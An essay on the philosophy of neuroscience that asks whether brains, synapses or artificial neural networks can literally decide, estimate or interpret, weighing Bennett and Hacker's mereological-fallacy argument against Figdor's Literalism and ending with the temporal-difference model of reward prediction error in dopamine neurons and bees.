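# Can a Neural Network or a Synaptic System Literally Decide, Estimate or Interpret?

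## What the question asks

Neuroscientists and computer engineers often write that a brain decides, a synapse estimates or a network interprets an image. People ordinarily use these verbs of one another. Philosophers call such words psychological predicates, and for more than two decades they have disagreed about what, if anything, the words mean when the subject of the sentence is neither a person nor an animal. Scientists may be using the words literally, so that "decides" means exactly what it means in "the judge decided", or they may be using them figuratively or with a new definition. If the use is literal, the sentences may be true, false or, as some philosophers hold, senseless. If it isn't, somebody has to work out what the sentences mean.

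In *The Astonishing Hypothesis* (1994), Francis Crick, who shared in discovering the structure of DNA, wrote that what people see is not what is really there: "it is what your brain believes is there". The brain, he wrote, "makes the best interpretation it can" from its earlier experience and the limited, ambiguous information that the eyes supply. In *Descartes' Error*, the neurologist Antonio Damasio argued that nobody could get through a day by calculating costs and benefits, and wrote that "our brains can often decide well, in seconds, or minutes". The neuropsychologist Chris Frith gave a simpler example in *Making Up the Mind* (2007). Sunlight comes from above, so bumps and hollows are shaded at opposite ends. Frith held that the brain has this regularity in its wiring and "uses this rule to decide whether an object is concave or convex".

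Research journals also contain examples, such as Kiani and Shadlen's (2009) *Representation of Confidence Associated with a Decision by Neurons in the Parietal Cortex*, published in *Science*. Engineers talk similarly about artificial networks. Someone checking a program that labels photographs may report that "the network decided this was a wolf". Floridi and Nobre (2024), in *Anthropomorphising Machines and Computerising Minds*, suspect that this technical vocabulary is the deepest source of confusion about artificial intelligence.

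Crick, Damasio and Frith were writing for general readers, and popular books are allowed some loose wording, so their sentences carry less weight than others. The philosopher Carrie Figdor, in *1. The Problem*, a post introducing her book *Pieces of Mind* (2018), sets popular science aside and asks only about the peer-reviewed literature. She had already shown in *On the proper domain of psychological predicates* (2014) that the verbs appear there too. She puts a report that four-month-old infants prefer displays resembling human walking next to a report that a certain kind of neuron prefers inputs at frequencies matching its own oscillations. This usage goes back at least to 1962, when David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel wrote of a cell "preferring" a slit of a particular width and orientation.

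The title of the 2009 paper is ambiguous, because "by neurons" can attach to "decision" or to "representation". The abstract shows that the second reading is right. Rhesus monkeys decided which way dots were moving on a screen, and neurons in the parietal cortex "represented" the forming of each decision and the monkey's certainty about it. Joulia Smortchkova, in her review of *Pieces of Mind*, gives this title as an example of wording that most readers would resist taking literally. It is a weaker example than it seems, because Kiani and Shadlen credit the neurons with a representation (an internal state that stands for something and can therefore be wrong about it) and say that the animal decides. They were less cautious in the University of Washington's news item on the study, where they wrote that "when the brain embraces truth, it does so in a graded way". A strict critic might nearly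 accept the abstract's wording but would certainly reject this sentence. The cautious wording is still in use. In *A population representation of the confidence in a decision* (2025), Zylberberg and Shadlen ask whether the neurons that support a decision also "encode" confidence.

### Neurons, synapses and artificial units

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other cells and sends brief electrical pulses, called spikes, down a fibre called an axon. The branches of the axon end at synapses, the junctions where one neuron affects the next, usually by releasing a chemical. Synapses differ in strength, and their strength changes with use. A synaptic system is a set of biological neurons and the adjustable synapses between them.

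The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on *The Philosophy of Neuroscience* gives the usual mathematical idealisation of a neuron. The inputs are the rates at which spikes arrive, and the output is the rate at which the neuron sends spikes on. Each input is multiplied by a weight, a number that represents the strength of the synapse through which it arrives. An artificial unit is a step in a computation that combines weighted inputs in the same way and passes on a number, with no cell involved. Many such units joined together make an artificial neural network, which turns one list of numbers into another.

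Real brain tissue fits the same description to some extent. The encyclopedia's example is the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to coordinate movement. The spike rates in the fibres that enter it form the input list, and the spike rates in the Purkinje cell axons that leave it form the output list. If the synapses onto the Purkinje cells change, the same input produces a different output.

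Training sets the weights of an artificial network. Engineers supply examples with the output they want for each, and a program measures how far the network's output is from the desired output, then adjusts the weights to reduce this error. This is like walking downhill in a space with one dimension for the error and one for each weight. For a network that labels photographs, the desired output is usually a label that a person chose.

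A unit is a simplified model of a neuron. A single weight represents the rate at which the sending cell releases neurotransmitter, the number and effectiveness of the receptors on the receiving cell, and the enzymes available in the gap between them. A spike rate leaves out the exact timing of the spikes. Unlike a unit, a neuron is alive and has to take in energy and repair itself. Nobody supplies the correct output for an animal's cerebellum, so any error signal there has to come from the animal's own body and surroundings.

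These differences may or may not affect whether a system decides. But someone who uses the similarity between units and neurons to argue that artificial networks must decide things if brains do has to show that deciding depends only on the features the two share. The mathematics alone isn't enough to show this, because it fits both systems by leaving out their differences.

### Meaning, attribute and explanation

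Frith's sentence about concave and convex shapes raises three questions that are easy to confuse. Does "decide" mean the same thing in that sentence as it does when a judge decides? Does the brain in fact decide? And does describing the brain this way help explain why people see bumps and hollows as they do?

Figdor distinguishes the first two with the example of belief. Asking what evidence would justify us in saying that something has beliefs is different from asking when the word "believes" is literal. She observes that when people object to the claim that neurons prefer things, their first response is usually "They don't mean it literally", and only later, if at all, do they say that the scientists lack sufficient reason for the claim.

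A sentence can be literal and still false, such as "Whales are fish." Smortchkova makes a similar point about Figdor's thesis, which concerns how to interpret psychological words in science and doesn't by itself imply that scientists apply them correctly. A sentence meant metaphorically can also be literally true. A coach who calls a player an animal is speaking metaphorically, but the player is biologically an animal. So even proof that Damasio meant "our brains decide" figuratively wouldn't settle whether brains decide.

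These two questions are connected in one way. If "the brain decides" makes no sense, it can't be true, and no recordings from neurons will make it true. In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), the neuroscientist Bennett and the philosopher Hacker conclude that it makes no sense, arguing that such words get their meaning from the behaviour of whole animals. In his foreword to the second edition (2022), the physiologist Denis Noble writes that many questions raised by scientific discovery are conceptual and can't be answered by further discovery alone, but that conceptual analysis can't cut itself off from discovery either. Both points seem right. An experiment can show what parietal neurons do while a monkey watches the dots, but someone must still say what activity would count as deciding.

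Usefulness is a separate question, because even a metaphor can be useful in science. The botanist Anthony Trewavas accepts that "plant neurobiology" is a metaphor, since plants have no neurons, but defends it because certain plant structures carry information much as neurons do. Bennett and Hacker are warier of figures of speech. According to a review of *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they object to descriptions of brains as knowing things or posing questions to themselves. The reviewer shares their worry that confused concepts lead researchers to ask incoherent questions. That is a claim about research and should be checked against research. Whatever Frith's sentence means, any reader can test it by looking at the shaded figure printed beneath it.

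Even if the brain literally decides that a shape is a hollow, one may still want to know how it decides. An answer that mentions a smaller decider inside the brain raises the same question about that decider. The traditional remedy is to break each capacity into simpler ones until only plain mechanism remains. On Smortchkova's account, Figdor denies that this is always necessary, since physicists may use one law for the rotation of planets and of atoms without having to replace "rotation" with a simpler word for atoms. Smortchkova replies that physicists do explain colour by something other than colour, namely the way objects reflect light. She concludes that one must judge case by case whether a capacity such as deciding needs this deeper kind of explanation. Her conclusion holds even if everything Figdor says about meaning is right.

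### What the three verbs require

"Decide" seems to require options and a commitment to one of them. A stone rolling down a forked gully ends up in one branch without committing to it. The textbook chapter *Decision-Making and Consciousness* (2021) defines a decision as a commitment to a proposition, action or plan, based on evidence, prior knowledge and expected outcomes. This commitment need not lead to any behaviour, and the decider can go back on it. Shadlen and Kiani (2013) give nearly the same definition but emphasise the values attached to the possible outcomes.

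The chapter leaves room for a weak and a strong standard of what counts as deciding. It allows that swimming, walking and grooming have branch points that "may be called decisions", though these behaviours run in sequence with little flexibility. A small circuit of neurons could presumably meet that weak standard. The chapter also says that a decision-maker has a policy, such as how much evidence to demand before answering "yes", and that others may praise or criticise the decision-maker for it, which nobody does with a neuron. It describes the change of state in a decision as a change in "the organism". Anyone who asks whether neurons decide should first settle which standard they mean.

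"Estimate" requires a quantity whose value doesn't depend on the estimate, and an attempt at that value that can be wrong. If a jar holds 520 sweets and someone guesses 400, the guess is out by 120. Fetsch, Kiani and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of Cortical Microstimulation on Confidence in a Perceptual Decision*, describe confidence as an estimate of the probability that the chosen option will be correct. Confidence can be wrong in this way, since a chooser can feel surer than the odds warrant. But statisticians have long used the word in a technical sense, in which the average of a sample is an estimate of the population average whether or not anybody believes it. A synapse might estimate only in that sense. Even then, something must make one number an estimate of another, and it isn't enough that the two vary together. A shelf sags more under heavier books, but we wouldn't say that a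 stiff shelf, which sags less, has underestimated their weight.

Of the three verbs, "interpret" seems to require the most. The material must be open to more than one reading, and the chosen reading must mean something to the interpreter. The psychologist Richard Gregory raised the issue in *Perceptual illusions and brain models*, where he asked how the brain "reads" reality from images and kept the verb in quotation marks. Whether a thing is food or poison, friend or foe, is not a property of its image on the retina, but it matters a great deal to the person or animal looking at it. When an artificial network labels a photograph "mushroom", it is unclear whether the label means anything to the network or only to the people who read it.

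Deciding, estimating and interpreting are also different activities in ordinary life. A surveyor may estimate the height of a tower without deciding anything, and someone who calls heads at a coin toss decides without estimating or interpreting anything. In Frith's case, choosing between concave and convex would be deciding, arriving at a depth in millimetres would be estimating, and taking a dark patch for a shadow would be interpreting. So a good argument that a system does one of these things is not an argument that it does the others.

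### The positions

Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' notice of *Pieces of Mind* lists four readings that Figdor considers: nonsense, metaphor, technical and literal. Other philosophers have added to them, and the main positions are these:

- On the whole-animal view, which critics call the Nonsense View, psychological predicates apply only to whole living creatures and to what behaves like them, so it makes no sense to say that a brain or a neuron decides.
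- On the literal view, at least some scientific sentences of this kind mean just what they appear to mean, and can be true.
- On the metaphor view, the scientist is speaking figuratively, as people do when they call a stock market nervous.
- On the technical view, which Figdor, in *4. The Technical View, and Summing Up*, treats as the strongest rival to her own, the verb has acquired a new scientific meaning and names something different from what it names in people.
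- On the part-for-whole reading, the figure of speech lies in the noun, so that "the brain decides" is a way of reporting that the person decides.
- Someone who takes the intentional stance, as Daniel Dennett calls it, treats a system as having beliefs and goals because doing so predicts what it will do.
- On the observer-relative view, a system interprets or decides only in relation to people outside it who use it or describe it in that way.

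## The view that only whole animals decide or interpret

The whole-animal view is the strictest of these positions. Its modern defenders start from a remark in section 281 of Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). An imagined critic asks whether Wittgenstein is saying that there is no pain without pain-behaviour. Wittgenstein replies that we can say that something sees, is deaf, or is conscious or unconscious only if it is a living human being or "resembles (behaves like) a living human being".

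Aristotle had made a similar remark in *De Anima*. He wrote that saying the soul is angry is like saying the soul weaves or builds, and that it is better to say that a man pities, learns or thinks with his soul. In *Only of a Human Being and What Behaves like a Human Being …*, Hacker (2024) identifies another forerunner, George Henry Lewes, who wrote in 1877 that "it is the man and not the brain that thinks".

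In *The Homunculus Fallacy* (1971), the philosopher Anthony Kenny used this line of thought to criticize theories of the brain. A homunculus is a little man. A theorist who explains sight by saying that the brain inspects an image has put a second viewer inside the first, which leaves seeing unexplained, just as a smaller decider inside the brain would leave deciding unexplained. Kenny objected more broadly to applying words for human activities to things that aren't enough like human beings. In *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle*, Bennett and Hacker (2006) credit Kenny with the point. They explain that they gave the error a different name because they had found that neuroscientists would dismiss the homunculus as childish and then immediately ascribe psychological attributes to the brain.

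The error is also called the mereological fallacy. Mereology is the study of parts and wholes, and the fallacy is to ascribe to a part of an animal what makes sense only of the whole animal. *Does your brain actually think?*, the Federation of European Neuroscience Societies (FENS) abstract of a talk by Hacker, gives two mechanical examples. An aeroplane flies, but its engines don't. An antique clock keeps time, but its fusée, the grooved cone that evens out the pull of the spring, doesn't. Flying and keeping time are wholly mechanical, so the point doesn't depend on minds being special or immaterial.

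Bennett and Hacker also trace what they see as the error to an earlier dualism. Charles Sherrington, John Eccles and Wilder Penfield, leading neuroscientists of the twentieth century, believed that a mind distinct from the brain does the thinking and perceiving. Their successors gave up the separate mind but ascribed its activities to the brain. Schaal (2005), in *Naming Our Concerns about Neuroscience*, summarizes the charge: neuroscientific theory remains largely dualistic even though neuroscientists equate the mind with the operations of the brain. This history may be accurate, but a sentence can come from a bad theory and still make sense, so the case against "the brain decides" needs a separate argument.

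### The argument from behaviour

Bennett and Hacker made their case in *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003) and defended it against Dennett and the philosopher John Searle in a joint volume, *Neuroscience and Philosophy* (2007). Without its many examples, the argument is this:

- A psychological predicate applies literally only to something that could, in normal circumstances, behave in ways that satisfy the criteria for that predicate.
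- Neither a brain nor any part of a brain could behave in those ways.
- Neuroscientists who write that the brain decides or interprets are using the words literally.
- Therefore what they write makes no sense.

The argument depends mainly on the word "criteria". Bennett and Hacker argue that some behaviour, such as groaning or limping, must already count as showing pain before anybody can correlate pain with anything else, including brain activity. Such behaviour is a criterion for pain, and knowing that it counts is part of knowing what "pain" means. A doctor may learn from experience that a certain rash goes with a certain illness, but nobody could have learned in this way that people in pain groan and limp, because they would first have needed a way to tell who was in pain. Children learn the word by learning when to apply it to others, and they learn to say "It hurts" partly as a substitute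 for crying.

Their most helpful example is a little girl who sees the cat run under the sofa and toddles over to look for it. We can say that she thinks the cat is under the sofa, even if her belief is rudimentary. Her brain can't toddle over, look under the sofa or seem nonplussed when there is no cat there. Nothing would count as a brain doing these things, even badly or on a small scale. To Dennett's suggestion that a part of the brain might "sort of believe" something, they reply that a brain is also "sort of" an ocean, since it has brain-waves.

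Bennett and Hacker treat knowledge and perception in the same way. An animal that knows something can respond to its surroundings in ways that an ignorant animal can't. If it sees a predator, it may leap aside. The brain makes such abilities possible, and they are willing to call it the vehicle of those abilities, but they hold that the animal has and uses them.

Deciding fits this pattern well. People show that they have decided by acting, announcing a choice or turning down the alternatives, and they show that the decision was hard by dithering first. What someone has decided also depends on the circumstances. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of someone who signs a document. The signature may pay a bill, oblige an admirer or witness a will, and the neural firing may well be the same each time, so we couldn't learn from a recording of the firing what the signer had decided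 to do. That is a good reason to doubt that a decision consists in neural firing alone. It is a weaker reason to deny that the brain decides, because the signer's brain is in the same circumstances as the signer. Anyone who wants to exclude the brain has to argue instead from its inability to do the things that show a person has decided.

### Why "nonsense" and not "false"

Bennett and Hacker call the claim that brains decide senseless, not false. They mean that it breaks the rules that give its words their meaning, not that it is gibberish. Christopher Humphries illustrates the idea in *Do Brains Think?* with the example of the East Pole. An explorer can neither find the East Pole nor fail to find it, because "east" names a direction with no end point. On the whole-animal view, a brain scan could not settle whether brains decide, just as an expedition could not settle whether there is an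 East Pole.

It follows that denying the claim is as meaningless as making it. Noble accepts this in his foreword to the second edition of *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience*, writing that if a property can't sensibly belong to something, it is meaningless to say either that the thing has it or that it doesn't. Yet Bennett and Hacker often write sentences such as "it is not the cerebral cortex that sees, but the animal". To be consistent, they have to offer these as reminders of how words are used, like telling a child that nobody can score a goal in chess.

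Bennett and Hacker challenge Searle's view that consciousness is a property of the brain by asking what kind of claim it is. They say it can't be an experimental result, because experiments could show only that certain neural states accompany an animal's being conscious. It isn't a report of how people use the word either, since we say that the student woke up, not that her brain did. Searle might be recommending a new usage, on which we call a brain conscious whenever its owner is. Bennett and Hacker accept that we could adopt this convention, but they think it would explain nothing further. The claim that the brain decides can be read in the same three ways, and the most promising is the third, as a recommendation of a new usage. Nobody can know in advance whether a new usage will add to an explanation, because that depends on what scientists do with it.

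One can also replace "makes no sense" with "can't be true" in the argument, which then concludes that sentences such as "the brain decides" are false. This version is an equally strong objection to those sentences, and it doesn't require believing that breaking a rule for a word produces nonsense. But Bennett and Hacker have a reason to want the stronger conclusion. If the sentences were merely false, a reader might hope that better instruments would one day show them to be true.

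### What the view leaves to neuroscience

Most of the experiments are still legitimate on this view. Bennett and Hacker list some questions they consider real, such as what the prefrontal cortices contribute to human thinking, why the brain has re-entrant pathways (connections that run back to the areas that feed them), and what the hippocampus and the neocortex each do when someone remembers. A neuroscientist can look for the neural structures an animal needs to see, and can match brain damage to lost abilities. For the monkeys that watched moving dots, a neuroscientist may ask which neurons have to fire for a monkey to decide and how their firing changes as it decides, but may not explain the monkey's deciding by saying that its brain decided.

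However, some research questions no longer make sense on this view. *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* treats it as a confusion to ask how the brain combines shape, colour and motion into an image of the object seen, and it rejects Hermann von Helmholtz and Richard Gregory's theory that perceiving is forming a hypothesis. Much of the talk of brains interpreting their input comes from that theory, so the whole-animal view is a bigger problem for "interpret" than for "decide".

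The book's introduction also says that it is "conceptually wrong" to think that the brain can store memories as the strength of synaptic connections. It attributes this mistake to Eric Kandel, Larry Squire and Bennett himself, one of the book's two authors. Metapsychology's review of the first edition also noted that the book's targets include Bennett's own 1994 work on memory. Bennett had therefore described synaptic systems in the usual way for years before he rejected that description. On his later view, an animal might be unable to remember without certain changes in its synapses, but the animal, not its synapses, remembers. The same objection would presumably apply to saying that a synapse "estimates", since a synapse is only part of the brain, which is itself only part of the animal.

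The objection also applies to cautious wording, such as Zylberberg and Shadlen's "encode". Bennett and Hacker argue that a code exists only where encoders and intended decoders agree on conventions, as with Morse code, and that in this sense there couldn't be a neural code. A botanist can work out past conditions from tree rings, but nobody encoded anything in the trunk. They object to talk of maps in the brain on similar grounds. Features of the visual field do correspond to positions in the visual cortex, but using a map requires reading it, knowing its conventions and finding the way by it, and brains do none of these things.

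This goes too far, because nobody agreed on the conventions of the genetic code, yet biologists use the term without confusion because they have said exactly what corresponds to what. The objection does work against the zoologist J. Z. Young, because he wrote that the brain contains knowledge and information just as books and computers do, and books contain them in the everyday sense. A scientist who gives "encode" a technical sense and keeps to it avoids the objection. Bennett and Hacker accept this in principle, since they say that neuroscientists are free to introduce new concepts and that their own criticism is only of the misuse of existing ones.

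That restriction may matter more now than it did in 2003. According to Buccella, Maoz and Mudrik (2024), neuroscientists used to describe the neural basis of mental phenomena as psychologists and philosophers had characterised them, but now try to redefine the phenomena in the light of neural findings. New definitions also need scrutiny, and Noble proposed a test for them in his foreword to the first edition. He suggested stating the opposite of the new claim and asking whether any conceivable experiment could distinguish between the two. The claim that a synapse interprets its input fails this test if "interprets" is left undefined, whereas the claim that synapses estimate passes if "estimate" means that a synapse's strength tracks some measurable quantity to within a stated error.

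### Behaviour and the state it shows

Searle objects mainly to the premise about criteria. A groan is evidence of pain, but it isn't the pain. In the 2007 volume he accuses Bennett and Hacker of "confusing the rules for using the words with the ontology", that is, with what exists. The old behaviourists treated the evidence for mental states as the states themselves, and he thinks followers of Wittgenstein make a subtler version of the same mistake. We may learn from behaviour when to apply the word "pain" without learning where pain occurs or what has it.

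The first half of this charge fails. Bennett and Hacker say outright that an animal may be in pain without showing it and may show pain-behaviour without being in pain. Humphries adds the example of reciting the alphabet in one's head, which involves no behaviour. The premise is that a predicate makes sense only when applied to the kind of thing that could show it in behaviour, which is different from claiming that a mental state consists in behaviour.

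Searle also complains that Bennett and Hacker look only for causally necessary conditions of consciousness, and says science should find sufficient ones. Humphries answers that this demand assumes from the start that physics can explain the mind away. A defender of the whole-animal view may not need that answer. If neuroscientists found brain processes that are always enough to make a person conscious, the person would still be the one who was conscious, so the defender could welcome the discovery.

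Paralysed people seem to present a harder problem, because they may feel pain and think clearly while unable to move. Hacker considers a patient who has been given curare, a muscle-paralysing drug, before surgery. He rejects the formula "no pain without pain-behaviour". He also rejects "no pain without the possibility of pain-behaviour" if "possibility" means what the patient can do at that moment. He means logical possibility, which he explains as what it makes sense to say. It makes sense to describe the patient as wincing, even though the drug prevents it, but he would say it makes no sense to describe a brain that way.

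This answer works for the patient, but it weakens the argument. Neither the patient nor the brain can wince, so the difference between them has to be that the patient is a human being, and wincing is something human beings do. The premise then relies on both behaviour and a prior judgement about which kinds of thing can be described as behaving in the relevant way. That judgement is close to what the argument was supposed to establish. Most people will share it about wincing, but they may be less sure about deciding, which has no typical bodily expression and which people often do in silence.

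Doctors sometimes use brain activity to judge whether a patient who cannot respond is conscious. Bennett and Hacker have a good reply to the suggestion that the brain itself satisfies the criteria in such cases. The doctors rely on correlations between brain activity and consciousness found earlier in people who could respond, and finding those correlations depended on behaviour. The doctors also conclude that the patient, rather than her brain, is conscious.

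Humphries thinks the most serious objection comes from W. V. Quine, who denied that philosophers can separate questions of meaning from questions of fact. If Quine was right, nobody can settle in advance of the science what it makes sense to say of a brain. Bennett and Hacker answer with examples. Zoologists' successes don't confirm that vixens are female, and the theorems of calculus rest on proof rather than on the success of Newton's mechanics. These examples suit their case, but "decides" could be more like "acid" than like "vixen". Chemists have changed their minds more than once about what counts as an acid, partly because of what they learned about acids, and it is hard to say how much of the change was in the word's meaning and how much in what chemists believed about acids. The literal view depends on "decides" being open to this kind of change, which Bennett and Hacker haven't ruled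 out.

Humphries still holds that brains don't think, and he argues that one can reach this conclusion without Wittgenstein. He draws on P. F. Strawson's *Individuals*, in which a person is a basic kind of thing with both physical and mental attributes, so "I am thin" and "I am happy" are about the same subject. If Strawson is right that this subject is the person, then ascribing happiness to the brain alone is a category mistake, whatever one thinks of criteria. Hacker doesn't accept this support, because he finds Strawson's division of attributes too close to Descartes.

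### Is the brain a part of a person?

Another objection concerns the name of the fallacy. Searle says that a brain is part of a person's body but not part of the person, so ascribing thought to the brain can't confuse a part with the whole. The philosopher Rom Harré argued similarly. According to Hacker's *Before the Mereological Fallacy* (2013), he added that the body is not part of the person "in the relevant sense" and that a person uses organs as tools.

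Bennett and Hacker reply that Wittgenstein was speaking of human beings, and that Jack's brain is as much a part of Jack as his legs are. Calling it part of a "person" sounds odd because we use that word to pick out human beings as responsible agents, setting their bodies aside. They offered an analogy in 2006, when the United Kingdom was still a member of the European Union. London was part of the United Kingdom but was not itself a member of the Union. Similarly, Jack can be a person and have a brain as a part without his brain being part of a person.

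Smit and Hacker (2014), in *Seven misconceptions about the mereological fallacy*, concede that the mereological fallacy is an "illicit predication" rather than a fallacy in the strict sense of an invalid argument. Someone commits it by attaching a predicate to the wrong kind of subject. They keep the word "fallacy" because people draw invalid inferences from the mistake. They also maintain that their account of organisms and parts fits with modern evolutionary theory.

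The idea of parts contributes less to the argument than the name "mereological fallacy" suggests. Bennett and Hacker themselves point out that a leg can hurt and a head can itch, and they agree that the stomach digests food even though the animal does too. So a part can have an attribute that the whole also has. Each verb needs its own argument for why it can't apply to a part, and for "decide" and "interpret" that argument is always that brains can't behave in the required ways. Bennett and Hacker also say that ascribing thought to a computer is a mistake but not a mereological one, which leaves open whether their argument against machines is equally good.

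Searle could also deny that the person and the brain are two different things. He calls human beings embodied brains, and if I am my brain, then whatever I decide, my brain decides. Bennett and Hacker object that I would then weigh three pounds and be seven inches tall. Searle can answer this objection. A driver who says "I'm parked outside" is talking about her car, and an embodied brain could similarly say "I weigh 160 pounds" and be talking about its body. It is harder for Searle to explain why we should describe ourselves this way when "I" already works well as a word for the whole human being.

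### Do neuroscientists and ordinary speakers mean it literally?

The remaining premise is that neuroscientists speak literally. When Bennett and Hacker put their criticism to neuroscientists, many answered that talk of the brain deciding is only a manner of speaking. *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* rejects this defence because neuroscientists typically ascribe psychological attributes to the brain in order to explain how human beings come to have them.

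Their main example comes from patients whose surgeons had cut the corpus callosum, the band of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga explained the patients' odd behaviour in experiments by saying that one hemisphere didn't know what the other could see, and that the left hemisphere then interpreted what the left hand was doing. Bennett and Hacker think that the only explanation anyone has is the cut fibres and the different functions of the two hemispheres, and that "knows" and "interprets" hide how little this explains. They are probably right about "knows", since the anatomy alone is enough to predict what a patient will fail to report. "Interprets" describes something more, because patients do give mistaken reasons for what the left hand does, but one can state this finding by saying that the patient interprets, rather than the left hemisphere.

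Gazzaniga has also written that the brain knows our decisions before we do. Here "the brain" can't be shorthand for the person, because the person doesn't yet know. So the premise is true of some sentences. It is doubtful for others, including Frith's remark about concave and convex shapes, which can be read figuratively, and it doesn't apply to the abstract in which Kiani and Shadlen say that the monkey decides. The accusation fails against any scientist who is speaking figuratively.

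Bennett and Hacker also appeal to what ordinary speakers say. They observe that when someone asks where a woman decided to get married, the answer is never "In the prefrontal lobes, of course". This is surely correct, but the question is about place, and people might still accept that her brain did the deciding. A survey could test this, but surveys that put "the brain decides" to ordinary speakers are hard to find. The nearest evidence is about free will. *A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will* reports how laypeople responded to a story about brain scans. It interprets ordinary views of the mind as "theory-lite", meaning that people assume little about what the mind is. On its account, people see a scientific story as a threat to free will when they think that brain activity competes with conscious thought as the cause of what someone does.

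If ordinary views are that uncommitted, ordinary speakers may have no firm rule against saying that a brain decides. But the study was about freedom, not the meaning of a verb, and a person might agree that "my brain decided before I did" while intending it no more literally than "my heart wasn't in it". A better survey would have people paraphrase "the brain decides" along with plain metaphors and plain literal sentences. If the result went against them, Bennett and Hacker could object that chess players don't change a rule by often breaking it. But on Wittgenstein's account the meaning of a word depends on its use, so if competent speakers regularly said that brains decide, and could explain what they meant, it would be difficult to maintain that they were talking nonsense.

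## The view that the words are literally true of neurons and other systems

Figdor starts from the fact that scientists, who are competent speakers, regularly write in their journals that neurons prefer things and that fruit flies decide. Her position in *Pieces of Mind*, which she calls Literalism, is that these scientists mean the verbs literally, and that the verbs refer to the same activity in a neuron or a fly as in a person. The claim of sameness matters most, because a word can be literal in two uses and still refer to different things, as "bank" does for a lender and a river's edge. Figdor denies that "decides" is ambiguous in this way.

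Literalism is a claim about how to read sentences that apply psychological words to neurons and other systems, not about whether those sentences are true. Figdor, in *3. Literalism (Expanded Somewhat)*, allows that the science may be bad and that only humans may have psychological properties. But she thinks there is plenty of evidence that other things have them too, and she uses it to argue for her reading, so she separates the two questions less than this concession suggests.

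Figdor compares what is happening to psychological words with what happened to words for materials. People once identified gold by its appearance. When chemists discovered its atomic structure, they had a better test, which ruled out pyrite even though it looks like gold. Figdor expects science to correct our use of "decides" too, mostly by extending it to new cases. We learn what vision is from our own, yet we accept that a mantis shrimp really sees. Some psychological words may be dropped, just as orichalcum, a metal that ancient authors mention, has no place in the periodic table. She rejects the idea that we already know what deciding is from observing ourselves.

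This is also the core of her answer to Bennett and Hacker. They say that the meaning of "decides" rules out applying it to a brain, but she thinks they treat the familiar features of human choices as essential without showing that they are. In *2. The Evidence*, Figdor also argues that the mereological fallacy is no fallacy. She again uses the example of rotation. A planet can't have planets as parts, but it and its parts can both rotate, so rules about objects don't automatically apply to activities. She admits that a leg may be unable to run if running by definition requires having legs. When Luke Roelofs asked her whether being part of a larger thing that decides might disqualify something from deciding, she rejected that restriction as well.

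Figdor's rotation example supports her view less than she suggests, because Bennett and Hacker already accept that a part can share some attributes with the whole. She still has to show that deciding is more like rotating than like running. She also claims that Bennett and Hacker have described the evidence that would convince them, and that scientists now have it. But as a commenter on her post pointed out, they wrote "we do not even know what would show that the brain has such attributes", so she has to argue that something would count as evidence.

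### Likeness and shared models

Figdor divides the evidence for extending a psychological word into two kinds. The first, qualitative evidence, is a likeness in behaviour or structure. Physicists relied on such a likeness when they pictured the atom as a miniature solar system, and biologists rely on one when they match organs that two species inherited from a common ancestor. Most of the evidence so far is qualitative. Figdor thinks its drawback is that people judge the likeness by comparing other things with themselves.

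Figdor draws quantitative evidence from mathematical models, which she illustrates with the Lotka–Volterra model, a pair of linked equations for the numbers of predators and prey. When there are many cod, sharks multiply and eat the cod faster than the cod can breed, and then the sharks go hungry and decline. A model in her sense consists of the equations and a construal, which specifies what the symbols stand for. Here they stood for fish in the Adriatic. Scientists have since applied the equations to foxes and rabbits, and to wages and jobs. They can choose where to try a model, but not whether the data fit it. If a model of a psychological capacity fits a new kind of thing, Figdor takes this as strong evidence, though not proof, that the thing has the capacity.

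Figdor presents the reasoning as an update of a familiar argument that other people have minds. I know that my mental states cause my behaviour, and I see other people behaving much as I do. The simplest explanation is that they have mental states too. In Figdor's version, scientists have a mathematical model that fits both my choices and the choices of others, and the simplest explanation is that its symbols stand for the same processes in all of us. These others include fruit flies, whose choices fit a model first developed for people, in which evidence builds up to a threshold. Figdor thinks that anyone who finds the old argument convincing should accept this one.

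### Reward prediction error

For neurons, her main example is the temporal difference model of learning. It describes how a learner could come to predict rewards from experience. At each moment the learner has a value V, which is the amount of reward it expects from then on. When the next moment comes, the model gives an error:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward just received, V(next) is the value of the new situation, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The result, δ, is the reward prediction error, or how much better or worse things went than expected.

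Suppose a light comes on before a monkey gets juice, but the juice follows only half the time. The monkey's expectation after the light is V(now) = 0.5, and since nothing more will come after the juice, V(next) = 0. The error is δ = 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5 if one unit of juice arrives, and δ = 0 + 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 if none does. The learner then moves V(now) by a small fraction of the error. If that fraction is a tenth, the juice raises the value to 0.55, and its omission lowers it to 0.45. As long as juice keeps coming half the time, these changes roughly cancel and the value stays near 0.5.

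If juice always follows the light, so that the value of the light has risen to 1, the error moves from the juice to the light that predicts it. The juice produces no error, because 1 − 1 = 0. But the monkey couldn't foresee when the light would come on, so V(now) was about 0 just before it did. With γ at 0.9, the light produces an error of 0 + 0.9 − 0 = 0.9.

In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997), Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague compared this model with recordings from monkeys' dopamine neurons, midbrain cells that release the chemical dopamine over large parts of the brain. An unexpected drop of juice produced a burst of spikes. After training, the burst came at the signal, and the juice itself no longer changed the firing. If the juice didn't come, the neurons fired less than usual at about the time it was due. This dip is the most impressive result, because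 nothing happened at that moment for the neurons to react to.

*How do neurons know?* (Churchland, 2004) describes a similar case in bees. Leslie Real stocked an enclosure with plastic flowers. Every blue flower held two units of nectar, while a third of the yellow ones held six and the rest held none, so both colours gave two units on average. The bees soon went to blue flowers 85 per cent of the time, but when he put ten units in a third of the yellow flowers, their choices changed. The bee brain has a neuron, VUMmx1, that responds to reward and connects to both sensory and motor regions. Montague and Dayan used an artificial neural network and concluded that VUMmx1's activity represents prediction error. For a bee that expects two units, a full yellow flower in the original experiment gives an error of 4 and an empty one gives −2.

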